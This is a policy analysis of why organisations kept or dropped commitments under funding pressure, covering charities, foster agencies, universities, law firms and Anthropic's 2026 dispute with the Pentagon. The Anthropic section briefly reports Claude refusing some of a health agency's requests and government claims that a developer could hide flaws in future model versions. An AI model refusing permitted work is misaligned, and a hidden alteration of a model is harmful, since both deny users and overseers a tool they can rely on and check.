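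The Salvation Army kept its commitment in the West only because its national leaders overruled the people who would have to manage without the money. Those leaders answered to supporters across the country, many of whom would have seen household benefits as a retreat from the organisation's teaching on marriage, whereas Yale's leaders answered to the researchers whose grants were at risk.

By June 2000, San Francisco had reached a decision on 6,470 contractors and found that 93.1% complied with its equal benefits rule, according to Goldstein (2000), in *Three Year Report on the San Francisco Equal Benefits Ordinance*. As with the Mexico City policy, many of those that complied had nothing at stake, because more than half either had no employees or offered no benefits that the rule covered. Without them, the share that failed to comply rises from 7% to about 14%. Even that may understate resistance,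 because more than 2,500 other contractors had not answered the city's requests for information.

The city approved 1,371 waivers in the rule's third year, mostly because only one source could provide the goods or services. The Salvation Army had made a similar argument without success, perhaps because the city thought other charities could serve meals and run shelters.

### Two foster agencies in Philadelphia

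In March 2018, a reporter told Philadelphia's Department of Human Services that two of its roughly 30 foster care agencies would not work with same-sex couples. Both agencies confirmed this and cited their religious beliefs about marriage. The city stopped sending new children to either one. The two agencies are the closest to a matched pair among these cases because they did the same work for the same city under the same contract term. The financial figures come from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Two foster agencies in Philly won't place kids with LGBTQ people* (2018).

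| | Bethany Christian Services | Catholic Social Services |
|---|---|---|
| City contract since | 1996 | 1997 |
| Foster care payments in 2017 | $1.3 million for 170 children | $1.7 million for 266 children |
| Share of the city's payments to foster agencies | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Response in 2018 | Changed its policy | Sued the city |

The city had a strong case for its contract term. It was paying private agencies to do public work, and the City of Philadelphia (2018) told the appeals court that no one has a right to sign a government contract and then demand different terms on religious grounds. It also argued that turning couples away stigmatised them, and that it could manage without one of its 30 agencies. It largely confined its pressure to the activity it was funding, and Catholic Social Services continued to run group homes and other services for the city throughout the dispute.

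Catholic Social Services replied that foster homes were empty while children needed them. State rules required it to assess the relationships in an applicant's home, and it believed that certifying a same-sex couple would endorse their relationship. As far as the court record showed, no same-sex couple had ever applied to it.

Bethany resumed work with the city in June 2018, after changing its local policy and arranging staff training with the mayor's office of LGBT affairs. Three months earlier, its spokesman had based the old policy on "foundational Biblical principles". In a statement quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *City resumes foster-care work with Bethany Christian Services* (2018), Bethany said its faith called it to work with vulnerable children, so Christians had to "remain in this space". It gave up the policy and kept the contract, having cited its faith in support of both.

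The agencies differed in who could change their policies. Catholic Social Services was part of the Archdiocese of Philadelphia, and its director could not revise Catholic teaching on marriage. Bethany's position came from a statement on marriage that its own board had adopted in 2007 and could withdraw.

The agencies also had different amounts to lose. The city's payments did not cover what Catholic Social Services spent on foster care, according to the Third Circuit's *Fulton v. City of Philadelphia* (2019), so losing the contract meant losing a religious mission but no surplus income. Bethany faced the same demand in Michigan, which a lawsuit in Philadelphia would not have resolved. It worked with more than 1,000 children in Michigan in 2018 and changed its policy there rather than lose its work in the state's foster care system, Christianity Today reported.

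In January 2021 Bethany's board dropped the policy nationwide, having earlier made a local exception to it. Gay City News' *In Reversal, Major Christian Adoption Agency Vows to Work With Same-Sex Couples* traces the board's decision to the agency's experience in Philadelphia. Five months later, the Supreme Court ruled for Catholic Social Services, which then settled with the city and resumed placements without having to accept same-sex couples, according to Catholic News Agency. Catholic Social Services had kept its policy, but it went without new foster placements for more than three years, apart from a few exceptions such as siblings of children already in its care.

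### What the refusers had in common

Strong belief does not distinguish the organisations that refused the money from those that did not. The Salvation Army and Bethany both based their policies on the Bible, and the Catholic Church settled in San Francisco but sued in Philadelphia.

The people who decided often did not have to absorb the loss themselves, which is a better clue to why organisations refused. The Senegalese affiliate followed its parent organisation, the Salvation Army's national leaders overruled its western region, and Catholic Social Services was bound by church teaching. But an outside authority does not always lead to refusal. Levada answered to the same church as Catholic Social Services, and he settled once the city offered wording he could accept.

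Most of the refusers whose finances are known had other funding. Brazil funded most of its own programme, and the Salvation Army was already paying more than half the cost of its contracted services in San Francisco. The Salvation Army took the same position in Portland, Maine, where the city paid only $60,000 towards a $400,000 meals programme, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Portland to Salvation Army*. Catholic Charities, which relied on San Francisco for 40% of its local budget, negotiated instead of refusing. This is consistent with the idea that dependence on a funder makes refusal harder, but the comparison rests on a handful of organisations that differ in many other ways.

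There is also little evidence about organisations that refused quietly. USAID told GAO that it named groups that declined its terms only if they had made their refusal public. GAO's list doesn't name the groups that declined three of the six refused USAID prime awards, so it is impossible to find out whether those groups had other donors, who decided to refuse, or whether they did any abortion work.

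## How did universities and law firms respond to federal pressure in 2025 and 2026?

At least six prominent universities and nine large law firms made deals with the second Trump administration after it pressured them. Harvard and four law firms sued instead, and trial judges ruled for all five. Similar organisations faced similar threats within a few months, so comparing those that made deals with those that sued should help to explain why some commitments hold. The law firms are more useful for this comparison than the universities, because Harvard was the only threatened elite university that sued.

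The demands were also much broader than in 2002, when the Pentagon wanted law schools to make one exception to one rule. In 2025 the government asked universities for long lists of changes. Some concerned voluntary policies, but others were already required by law, so a university that agreed to those was not giving up a voluntary commitment.

### Columbia's settlement

The government began cancelling Columbia's grants more than two months before it announced that the university had broken the law. Waugh gives the dates in *United States Investigation of Columbia University* (2025), an entry in a database of civil rights cases. Federal agencies announced a review of the university's grants and contracts on 3 March 2025. Four days later the government began cancelling grants, saying that Columbia had failed to address harassment of Jewish students. On 22 May the Department of Health and Human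 Services announced that Columbia had violated Title VI, the law against discrimination by race or national origin in federally funded programmes.

By then Columbia had already made concessions. On 21 March it announced changes to campus security and student discipline, and the settlement it signed on 23 July made them binding. Columbia also agreed to pay the government $200 million over three years and another $21 million to settle employment discrimination investigations, according to its *Our Resolution With the Federal Government*. In return, the government agreed to restore most of the cancelled grants and let the university compete for new ones.

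The cancelled grants were worth about $400 million, but Columbia University's *Resolution Agreement Frequently Asked Questions* puts the potential loss in the billions. The government had also stopped paying for work on other grants and barred faculty from competing for new ones. Columbia's accreditation, its students' financial aid and its international students' visas were at risk too.

Columbia says it considered suing but concluded that a court might restore its existing grants but not its eligibility for future ones, and that a lawsuit would leave the investigations open. The point about future grants is a good one, although Columbia was defending a decision it had already made. An agency that wants to avoid funding a university can reject its next application, and the reason is hard to prove. The settlement only partly protects Columbia against this, since it releases the university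 from claims about past conduct but doesn't rule out new investigations.

The government presented its deal with Columbia as enforcement of civil rights law. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says the deal restores fairness, merit and safety, and emphasises the government's new access to hiring and admissions data. Columbia did not admit to breaking the law, but its leaders repeatedly acknowledged that Jewish students and staff had suffered painful incidents and that the university needed reform. Some of the changes may therefore have had support inside Columbia before the government cancelled any grants.

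### Harvard's refusal

The federal antisemitism task force sent Harvard a letter demanding sweeping changes to its handling of protests, its academic work and its admissions. Harvard refused, and the government froze more than $2.2 billion in grants, according to Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts*. Harvard sued.

In September 2025 a judge ruled that the cuts to Harvard's funding were illegal retaliation. Her ruling restored more than $2.6 billion, and payments have resumed (KSAT, *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts*, 2026). The government appealed. At a hearing on 5 October 2026, its lawyer argued that the dispute was about contracts and belonged in a different court, and that there is "no First Amendment right to money" (The Harvard Crimson, *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit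 to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts*, 2026). The three judges did not rule immediately, so Harvard could still lose the money.

Refusing was expensive for Harvard despite a court victory. Its legal costs reached $126.6 million in a year, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Harvard Has No Entitlement to Federal Billions, Federal Lawyer Tells Appeals Court*, an article sympathetic to the government. That is more than half of what Columbia agreed to pay, although the figure appears to cover all of Harvard's legal work, not just this dispute. The administration also tried to stop Harvard from enrolling foreign students and threatened its tax exemption.

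The Free Beacon reports that Harvard also made limited policy changes in the direction the government wanted while denouncing the pressure. The government's lawyer said that Harvard's own task force on antisemitism had recommended some of the same reforms. If so, the government had better grounds for some of its demands than Harvard's account suggests, but Harvard might also have made those changes without any threat.

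Harvard's wealth probably helped it refuse, but Harvard was also very rich in 2002, when it let military recruiters in. One difference is that the demands in the 2025 letter were broader, covering much of how the university ran itself. An organisation may give up one policy to protect its budget but still refuse to give up control over its policies in general.

### The other universities that settled

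Associated Press (2025) reported that the administration called the Columbia agreement a road map for settlements with other colleges. The dates and most of the sums below come from *Columbia and Beyond*, a list by the National Association of Scholars, an advocacy group. The Cornell figures come from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on Cornell's settlement, and the Northwestern figures come from that university's agreement.

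| University | Date of settlement | Money promised |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 30 June 2025 | None |
| Columbia | 23 July 2025 | $200 million to the government and $21 million for employment claims |
| Brown | 30 July 2025 | $50 million |
| Virginia | 22 October 2025 | None |
| Cornell | 7 November 2025 | $30 million to the government and $30 million for research programmes |
| Northwestern | Late 2025 | $75 million to the government |

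The payments are a poor measure of how much each university conceded. The University of Pennsylvania paid nothing but agreed to change its policy on transgender people. *A New Federal Playbook for Higher Education Oversight* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, notes that Pennsylvania's agreement was narrower than Columbia's and Brown's.

In October 2025 the administration also made universities a general offer to join a "Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education". The AAC&U, an association of colleges and universities, objected that the administration was using public funding to impose its own ideology. Separate deals continued, with Virginia settling three weeks after the offer and Cornell about two weeks after that.

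### Which terms changed a voluntary policy?

Columbia argues that much of what it signed only repeats the law. It says that the hiring clause restates Title VII, the law against employment discrimination, and that the admissions clause is consistent with current law.

Dorf on Law's *Will the Columbia and Brown Agreements Affect Student Body Diversity?* (2025) quotes the admissions clause that both agreements share. Under that clause, the university may not "unlawfully preference applicants" by race, colour or national origin. The Supreme Court had ruled against racial preferences in admissions in 2023, so the clause prohibits only what was already illegal. Northwestern's agreement omits "unlawfully". The omission makes little difference to ordinary racial preferences, but Northwestern would find it harder to defend a borderline practice by arguing that it was legal.

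Northwestern's agreement contains clear examples of both kinds of term.

| Subject | Status before the settlement | What the university agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment of Jewish students | Title VI already prohibited it | To make staff aware of the law and uphold it |
| The "Deering Meadow Agreement" with student protesters, April 2024 | Voluntary | To end it and reverse the policies that followed from it |
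| Rules on protests, displays and harassment | The university's own rules | To keep them for three years unless the government consents to a change |
| Diversity statements in faculty hiring | Voluntary, and already gone when the university signed | To confirm to the government that it had removed them |
| Hormone treatment and surgery for transgender patients under 18 | The university's own medical policy | To provide neither |

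Northwestern wrote its protest rules itself, and the settlement did not change them. But for three years, the university may not revise them without the consent of an official at the Department of Justice.

A clause that restates the law can also have practical consequences. Columbia must report regularly to an independent monitor on its admissions and hiring. Northwestern must publish statistics every year on the race, grades and test scores of the applicants it admits and rejects. A university that knows officials will study these figures may drop lawful practices that might look suspicious.

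By the time Northwestern signed its agreement, it had ended race-based scholarships and stopped requiring diverse lists of job candidates. It may have done so to get its grants back, to comply with the Supreme Court's ruling, or because its leaders no longer wanted the policies. The agreement records that the changes had happened but not when or why.

The timing is clearer at Columbia, where the trustees moved control of the board that judges student protesters from the University Senate to the provost's office on 20 March 2025, less than two weeks after the first grant cancellations. But some people at Columbia had already wanted this change. *Items related to the Columbia Deal* (2025), a collection of documents, includes a newsletter from the alumni group Stand Columbia that calls the move "long-overdue". Outside pressure can strengthen one side of an existing dispute within an organisation.

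Eight days before it settled, Columbia said it would incorporate the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism into its handling of discrimination complaints. Stand Columbia was less impressed by this change. In the same newsletter, it called the move "a symbolic gesture" because the office concerned was already supposed to consider that definition under federal guidance. The group wanted more reform, so it had no reason to play down Columbia's resistance, and its criticism is a good description of symbolic compliance.

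### What the orders threatened to do to law firms

President Trump issued five executive orders and one memorandum against six law firms in the spring of 2025. *Fealty Oaths*, a study of the court records in the firms' lawsuits, notes that the orders were open retaliation for legal work the president disliked. One firm, WilmerHale, had employed Robert Mueller, who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election. Trump also described the firms' diversity policies as unlawful discrimination.

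The orders barred the firms' lawyers from federal buildings and ended the firms' government contracts, according to ProPublica. Lawyers also stood to lose their security clearances. The greatest danger was to the firms' other business. Verdict's *Trump versus Big Law* reports that federal contractors had to disclose their dealings with the firms. Contractors therefore had a reason to find other lawyers, even for work unrelated to the government. The Pentagon's ban on its suppliers doing business with Anthropic worked in a similar way a year later.

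The government can reasonably decide who enters its buildings and who sees its secrets, and it has a duty to enforce discrimination law against law firms as well as other employers. But it can do these things without finding out which companies use a particular firm. The orders also included complaints about the firms' past clients, which made the orders hard to defend as ordinary security measures.

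### Which firms settled?

Paul Weiss, a New York firm, was the first to settle. On 20 March 2025 it promised $40 million in free legal work for causes the administration supported, and Trump withdrew the order against it. Eight more firms then pledged a total of $900 million, as Strom reports in *Paul Weiss Deal With Trump Haunts Industry One Year Later* (2026). Four of the eight were under investigation for their diversity policies and pledged $125 million each, according to Axios' *As Big Law folds to Trump, some D.C. firms are fighting* (2025). The other four therefore pledged $400 million in total.

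The firms also agreed to revise or scrap diversity initiatives, according to Best Law Firms' *Trump's Campaign Against Big Law Isn't Over*. The exact terms are hard to establish because the president announced the deals on social media and the firms sometimes described them differently. In November 2026 a federal judge ordered the White House to produce its records on the deals, as Knezevich reports in *White House Ordered To Provide Docs On BigLaw Deals* (2026).

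The firms that the president had formally named were the most likely to fight. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued. Covington & Burling, which the president had named in a memorandum, neither sued nor settled. Paul Weiss was the only one of the six to make a deal, according to *Ethics & Independence in Trump's War on Big Law*, an essay in the California Law Review. The other eight firms that settled did so before the president had issued any order against them (Lat, *Trump Executive Orders Expose—And Exploit—Biglaw Vulnerability*).

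A firm can challenge an order in court only once the order has been issued. The president may also have chosen firms that were more willing to fight him, since he picked several for having opposed him before. Any firm that ignored a private warning would be missing from this count.

John Morley, a professor at Yale Law School, attributes the split to the kind of work the firms did. In Bloomberg Law's *Trump War on Big Law Exposes Wall Street Firms' Soft Underbelly* (2025), he argues that Paul Weiss, Skadden, Willkie and Milbank had built their corporate practices by hiring star lawyers, whom rivals would probably have poached during a long fight with the president. Such a firm can collapse quickly, because its most valuable partners can take their clients with them. A partner who expects the others to leave has reason to leave early, even if that partner thinks the firm will win in court.

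This would explain why wealth did not make the firms independent. Kirkland & Ellis, one of the firms that settled before receiving an order, had revenue of $8.8 billion in the previous year. A pledge of $125 million is about 1.4% of that, a small expense compared with losing the partners who bring in the business. But Morley's comparison covers only a few firms, and a proper test would have to include corporate firms that did not settle when the administration threatened them.

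The timing of each firm's decision also mattered. Above the Law's *An Apologist for Law Firm Capitulation* (2025) defends Paul Weiss by arguing that it had to choose before it knew whether the courts would strike down the orders or whether other firms would settle. If an order stood, the firm might go out of business. This defence is weaker for the firms that settled later, because some of the firms that sued had quickly won temporary protection. But by then, a firm that refused also had to worry about competitors that had already protected themselves by settling.

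### What the firms gained and lost

The settling firms avoided the orders but lost a somewhat larger share of their lawyers than those that did not settle. Lat's *Trump Deals For Biglaw Are A Data Point—But Not Destiny* uses figures from SurePoint, which tracks law firm hiring, for the American offices of 14 firms between 1 March and 8 September 2025. The nine that settled shrank by an average of 4.9%, compared with 2.8% for the five that did not, including Covington. Both groups shrank more than the country's 100 largest firms, which shrank by 1.7% on average.

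A difference of two percentage points between such small groups could easily be due to chance. Among the settling firms, Milbank grew by 5%, while Cadwalader lost 11% of its lawyers and A&O Shearman lost 10%, though A&O Shearman had merged the year before and had already announced cuts to its partnership. Perkins Coie, which sued, lost 8%. Lat warns against treating the figures as proof that the deals drove lawyers away.

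Paul Weiss has the clearest losses. In the year after its deal, 224 associates left, up from 128 the year before, and its hiring of lawyers fell by about a quarter. Some partners also left, including Damian Williams, a former federal prosecutor, who moved to Jenner & Block and praised it for not shying away from hard fights. Paul Weiss was the first to settle and had a reputation for defending civil liberties, so its lawyers may have reacted more strongly than those at other firms that settled.

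The evidence about clients is mostly anecdotal. Best Law Firms' *How Law Firms Respond to Executive Orders May Cost Them Clients* describes company lawyers who wondered whether a firm that would not defend itself would stand up to the government for a client. A recruiter told the ABA Journal, in *Some want to leave law firms with White House agreements*, that partners were changing firms over the deals, but "not as much as you might expect". She also said that some associates wanted to avoid both firms that had settled and firms that had sued.

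The four firms that refused and sued all increased their profits per partner in 2025, according to Relman's *Big Law Firms Who Surrendered to Trump's Demands Ended up Losing*, an opinion column by a civil rights lawyer. The courts blocked the orders before they could do their full damage, so these results do not show that the firms could have survived without that protection. The government is still trying to revive the orders, and the appeals court had apparently not yet ruled in November 2026, judging by Simson's *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court* (2026).

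### Organisations that the government did not name

The pressure also seems to have changed the behaviour of firms that never faced an order. Large firms took part in about 75% of lawsuits against Trump's executive orders in his first term but 15% in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Is Standing Down When It Comes to Standing Up*. A different mix of cases and plaintiffs may explain part of the fall. But a lawyer at the National Immigrant Justice Center, which relies on volunteers from large firms, told a court that its usual partners had stopped taking new cases "due to messaging from the White House".

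This is unusually direct evidence that firms complied in advance. But not every firm stopped. Gibson Dunn represented groups that help unaccompanied immigrant children, and partners at Milbank continued to oppose the administration in court after their firm settled.

Most university leaders preferred quiet resistance to open refusal. In a survey that The Washington Times (2026) reported, 56% of college presidents described their response as "strategic compliance", meaning they did the minimum while looking for ways to maintain their institutions' commitments. Only 2% chose "active resistance" through lawsuits or public advocacy, and most of the rest quietly did more than the minimum. These are self-descriptions, and "strategic compliance" is a flattering term that could cover both a college that kept its programmes under new titles and one that cut them reluctantly.

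Speaking out collectively was easier than suing. Heterodox Academy, which promotes diversity of opinion in universities, combined the signatures on an April 2025 protest letter with federal data on colleges. Private institutions made up 60% of the signatories, and most of the institutions recently named in Education Department investigations had signed. Colleges were less likely to sign in states that had voted more heavily for Trump, perhaps because public universities there also depend on state politicians. But signing the letter put no particular policy at risk, so the data cannot show which colleges would have given up money.

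An executive order of January 2025 put pressure on federal contractors by requiring them to certify that they ran no diversity programmes that violated anti-discrimination law. The law already prohibited such programmes, but a contractor that certifies wrongly may also face a fraud claim. Because the boundary between lawful and unlawful programmes is disputed, a cautious company has a reason to end programmes that are probably legal.

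A contractor that ended a diversity programme in 2025 may have feared losing its contracts, but it may also have been reacting to the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on university admissions or have wanted to drop the programme for years. Comparing contractors with similar companies that sell nothing to the government would help separate these explanations. If both groups cut their programmes at the same rate after the order, the certification probably had little effect. If contractors cut more, the difference would be a rough measure of the effect of the fear of losing contracts.

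## What happened when the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept all lawful uses?

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude but refused to drop two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then excluded the company from its work and tried to make its suppliers cut ties with it too. Both limits and a narrower version of the exclusion were still in place in late November 2026.

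Most of the chronology comes from the August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The judge ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, but the government did not dispute most of the facts she set out.

### A policy that the Pentagon had accepted

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one, but it always contained the two limits.

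The Pentagon did not treat them as a security problem at the time. Its security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it to support top secret projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August Anthropic announced a deal to supply all three branches of the government.

The government later cited one failure from this period. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

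Anthropic could not enforce the two limits technically, because it delivers a finished model that it cannot alter or shut down after approval. The model goes to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it before approving it. It does not change after that. Claude Gov records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the feature cannot block requests.

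The limits therefore worked only if officials and contractors honoured the contract. The Pentagon presumably expected that they would, since otherwise it could have signed the contract and ignored the limits.

### From the first demand to the deadline

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". From 4 December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in these talks.

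Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 made a compromise harder. It required the "any lawful use" clause, in a section that rejected "utopian idealism" in favour of "hard-nosed realism". Michael had been negotiating a single contract, but a deal that kept Anthropic's two limits would now have been an exception to a department-wide order.

The argument also became public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for a hard line against abuses of AI by democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. News reports described both sides' positions and quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

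Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

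The judge later pointed out that these threats conflicted, because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated Anthropic as a danger to it. But a department can depend on a product and still distrust its supplier, and the supplier's limits matter more as that dependence grows.

The next day, the Pentagon began preparing for a refusal by asking Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they relied on Claude, according to Mint's *Pentagon taps Boeing, Lockheed Martin in first step to blacklist Anthropic*. A senior official said that removing Claude would be very difficult and that the Pentagon would make sure Anthropic would "pay a price for forcing our hand".

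Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and the ban on contractors' dealings with the company. Anthropic replied that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two limits.

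The formal justification came afterwards. Michael, who had led the Pentagon's negotiations, wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. Hegseth had used two statutes, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), so the company had to bring challenges in two courts.

Anthropic's narrowing of its policy may never have taken effect, because the two sides did not sign the new contract. It still shows how much the company was willing to concede to make a sale, before it faced any penalty.

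### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's demand covered only lawful uses. Congress and the courts already restrict surveillance of Americans and the use of force, and officials who exceed those limits are accountable for doing so. Anthropic wanted to add restrictions that no legislature had passed. Thubron reported in *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label* that a Pentagon official told reporters the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command".

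There was also a practical argument that commanders need to know before an operation what they can use a tool for. A commander and a software company may judge differently whether surveillance counts as "mass" surveillance or whether a weapon is fully autonomous. Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but soldiers under attack cannot wait for a company's approval.

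Michael also objected to Claude's training. He said it gives Claude "a different policy preference" that could "pollute" the supply chain and leave troops with ineffective weapons and body armour, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. Removing a restriction from the usage policy would not fix a model whose training makes it less helpful to an engineer designing a missile. The refusals at the public health agency make this worry more plausible. But every developer trains its models to favour some behaviours over others, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

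Hegseth also said that other vendors had not raised such concerns. A buyer with several suppliers has good reason to want the same terms from all of them. If one gets an exception, the others may ask for their own, and users have to remember which model they can use for which task. The other vendors' silence suggests that the Pentagon's terms were commercially acceptable, but it is not evidence about whether Claude could safely run an autonomous weapon.

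### Anthropic's case

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. On autonomous warfare, it argued that Claude was not reliable enough, given how serious a mistake could be. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and was "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's operational expertise.

A manufacturer is well placed to make this kind of judgement, and a better model could make the limit unnecessary. However, the Pentagon tests each model itself before approving it, and could reasonably want to decide on its own evidence whether the model was reliable enough. The two sides could therefore disagree about who should judge reliability even if they agreed that it mattered.

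Amodei argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an analyst might lawfully study one person's public posts and movements, but no agency has enough analysts to do this for everyone. A model could do it for millions of people without breaking any rule written with human analysts in mind. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

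The surveillance limit is harder to defend against the Pentagon's point about accountability. Anthropic knows more than legislators do about how its model fails, but deciding that a law is out of date is normally their job. The company's best answer is that it was only refusing to supply its own product for two purposes, not trying to stop the government from doing anything. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the company told the appeals court that the department was free to choose its contractors.

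Mint reported that in February 2026 Claude was the only AI model running in the military's classified systems. Until the Pentagon had a substitute, Anthropic's limits on Claude were effectively limits on any use of AI in those systems. Anthropic would have little power to block uses once the Pentagon could replace Claude.

Anthropic also told the court that dropping the two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The charities that gave up government money said much the same about their own policies. Anthropic's purpose evidently did not depend on the other restrictions it had agreed to drop.

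### Where the two accounts differ

The disagreements over fact mattered because the Pentagon justified the designation mainly by what Anthropic might do to its model.

| Point in dispute | The Pentagon's account | Anthropic's account | Evidence in the August order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of Claude during an operation | Anthropic could disable or alter it | It has no access after delivery | The government dropped this claim and argued instead that a future version could contain hidden changes |
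| Approval of operations | Anthropic wanted a role in the chain of decisions | It wanted only its usage limits | The judge found no sign of any other demand |
| Objection to a past operation | An Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use when talking to a software supplier | Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection | Nothing shows what worried the executive, or that the company tried to stop the use |
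| Uses that the limits ruled out | In November, Michael listed battlefield management and weapons development | Lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | By the end of the talks, Anthropic was insisting only on these two |

Michael gave the list in the last row in a television interview, which Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes. He may have been describing the terms that Anthropic had offered to give up, since those concessions were part of a contract that nobody signed. If he was describing Anthropic's final position, his account conflicts with the court record.

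The argument about future versions is harder to settle. The Pentagon decides when to install a new model and tests it first, but a test can miss a deliberately hidden flaw. The Washington appeals court accepted in September that Anthropic's role in training and updating the model was enough to create a risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

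The two sides also disagree about why the government punished Anthropic. The government said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. The California judge concluded that the government wanted to make an example of the company for criticising it in public. The appeals court attributed the designation to the refusal itself, in an April order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The reason matters to other suppliers because, if Anthropic was punished for the publicity, a private refusal might have led to a much lighter punishment.

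In February, Hegseth offered to drop the matter if Anthropic accepted the terms, and he probably would have. But if the government's later reasoning is taken at face value, accepting might not have protected the company. Government lawyers wrote that Anthropic could secretly alter its model whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon, and that risk would have remained after Anthropic signed.

### What the refusal cost

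The contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size, worth up to $100 million a year. Anthropic refused in the first quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $4.8 billion according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, or $19.2 billion at an annual rate.

| What Anthropic stood to lose | Amount | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon agreement | Up to $100 million a year | About 0.5% |
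| All contracts with government agencies | Not stated | Less than 1%, by the company's own figure |
| Business at risk if all the government's measures stayed in force | "Multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 | At least 10%, if "multiple" means two or more |

The second row comes from the company's prospectus for its stock market listing, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The first and third rows are calculations from the first-quarter figure. Revenue rose during the year, so the share for all of 2026 would be lower in both rows.

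Anthropic could easily afford to lose the sale, unlike Catholic Charities in San Francisco, which depended on the city for much of its budget. The government's other measures threatened far more of the company's business.

On 5 March Anthropic told its customers that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them, because it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. That is compatible with its forecast to the court of these larger losses, which assumed that every measure stayed in force, including the much wider ban on contractors. But in April the appeals court saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

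Anthropic lost some business immediately. The Treasury and the State Department were among the agencies that moved to drop Claude within days. A partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. But Microsoft, Google and Amazon said they would keep offering Claude to customers for work unconnected with the Pentagon, The Hans India reported. Amazon's cloud business and Google had their own money at stake, since Anthropic told the appeals court that each owned at least a tenth of the company.

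Anthropic then grew quickly despite the dispute. A funding round valued it at $965 billion, according to GovConWire's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for Proposed IPO*. Its listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, and the shares closed that day 17% above the offer price, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

The government had cited Anthropic's growth in the spring as proof that it had suffered little harm. The judge gave this little weight because she had suspended the president's order, the contractor ban and one of the two designations on 26 March, when they had been in force for only four weeks.

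Her suspension did not cover the second designation, which remained in force. Anthropic's growth since March is therefore reasonable evidence that the company can prosper while shut out of Pentagon work, but weak evidence of how it would have fared under the full contractor ban. The company might also have grown faster without the dispute. According to Adevărul, Anthropic claims the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

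The dispute also remains a risk for investors. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of possible "material revenue losses" from the government's actions, and *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists the Pentagon among the dangers the company disclosed.

### Why the government still wanted Claude

On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In his risk memo two days earlier, he had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

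The most likely explanation is that the Pentagon needed the product. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built to help the military identify targets, and American forces reportedly used it during strikes on Iran. Michael admitted that Claude was "not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop". Hegseth's announcement had required Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. The Pentagon may also have used the designation to get better terms, which would fit with Michael's haste to close a deal once it was in place.

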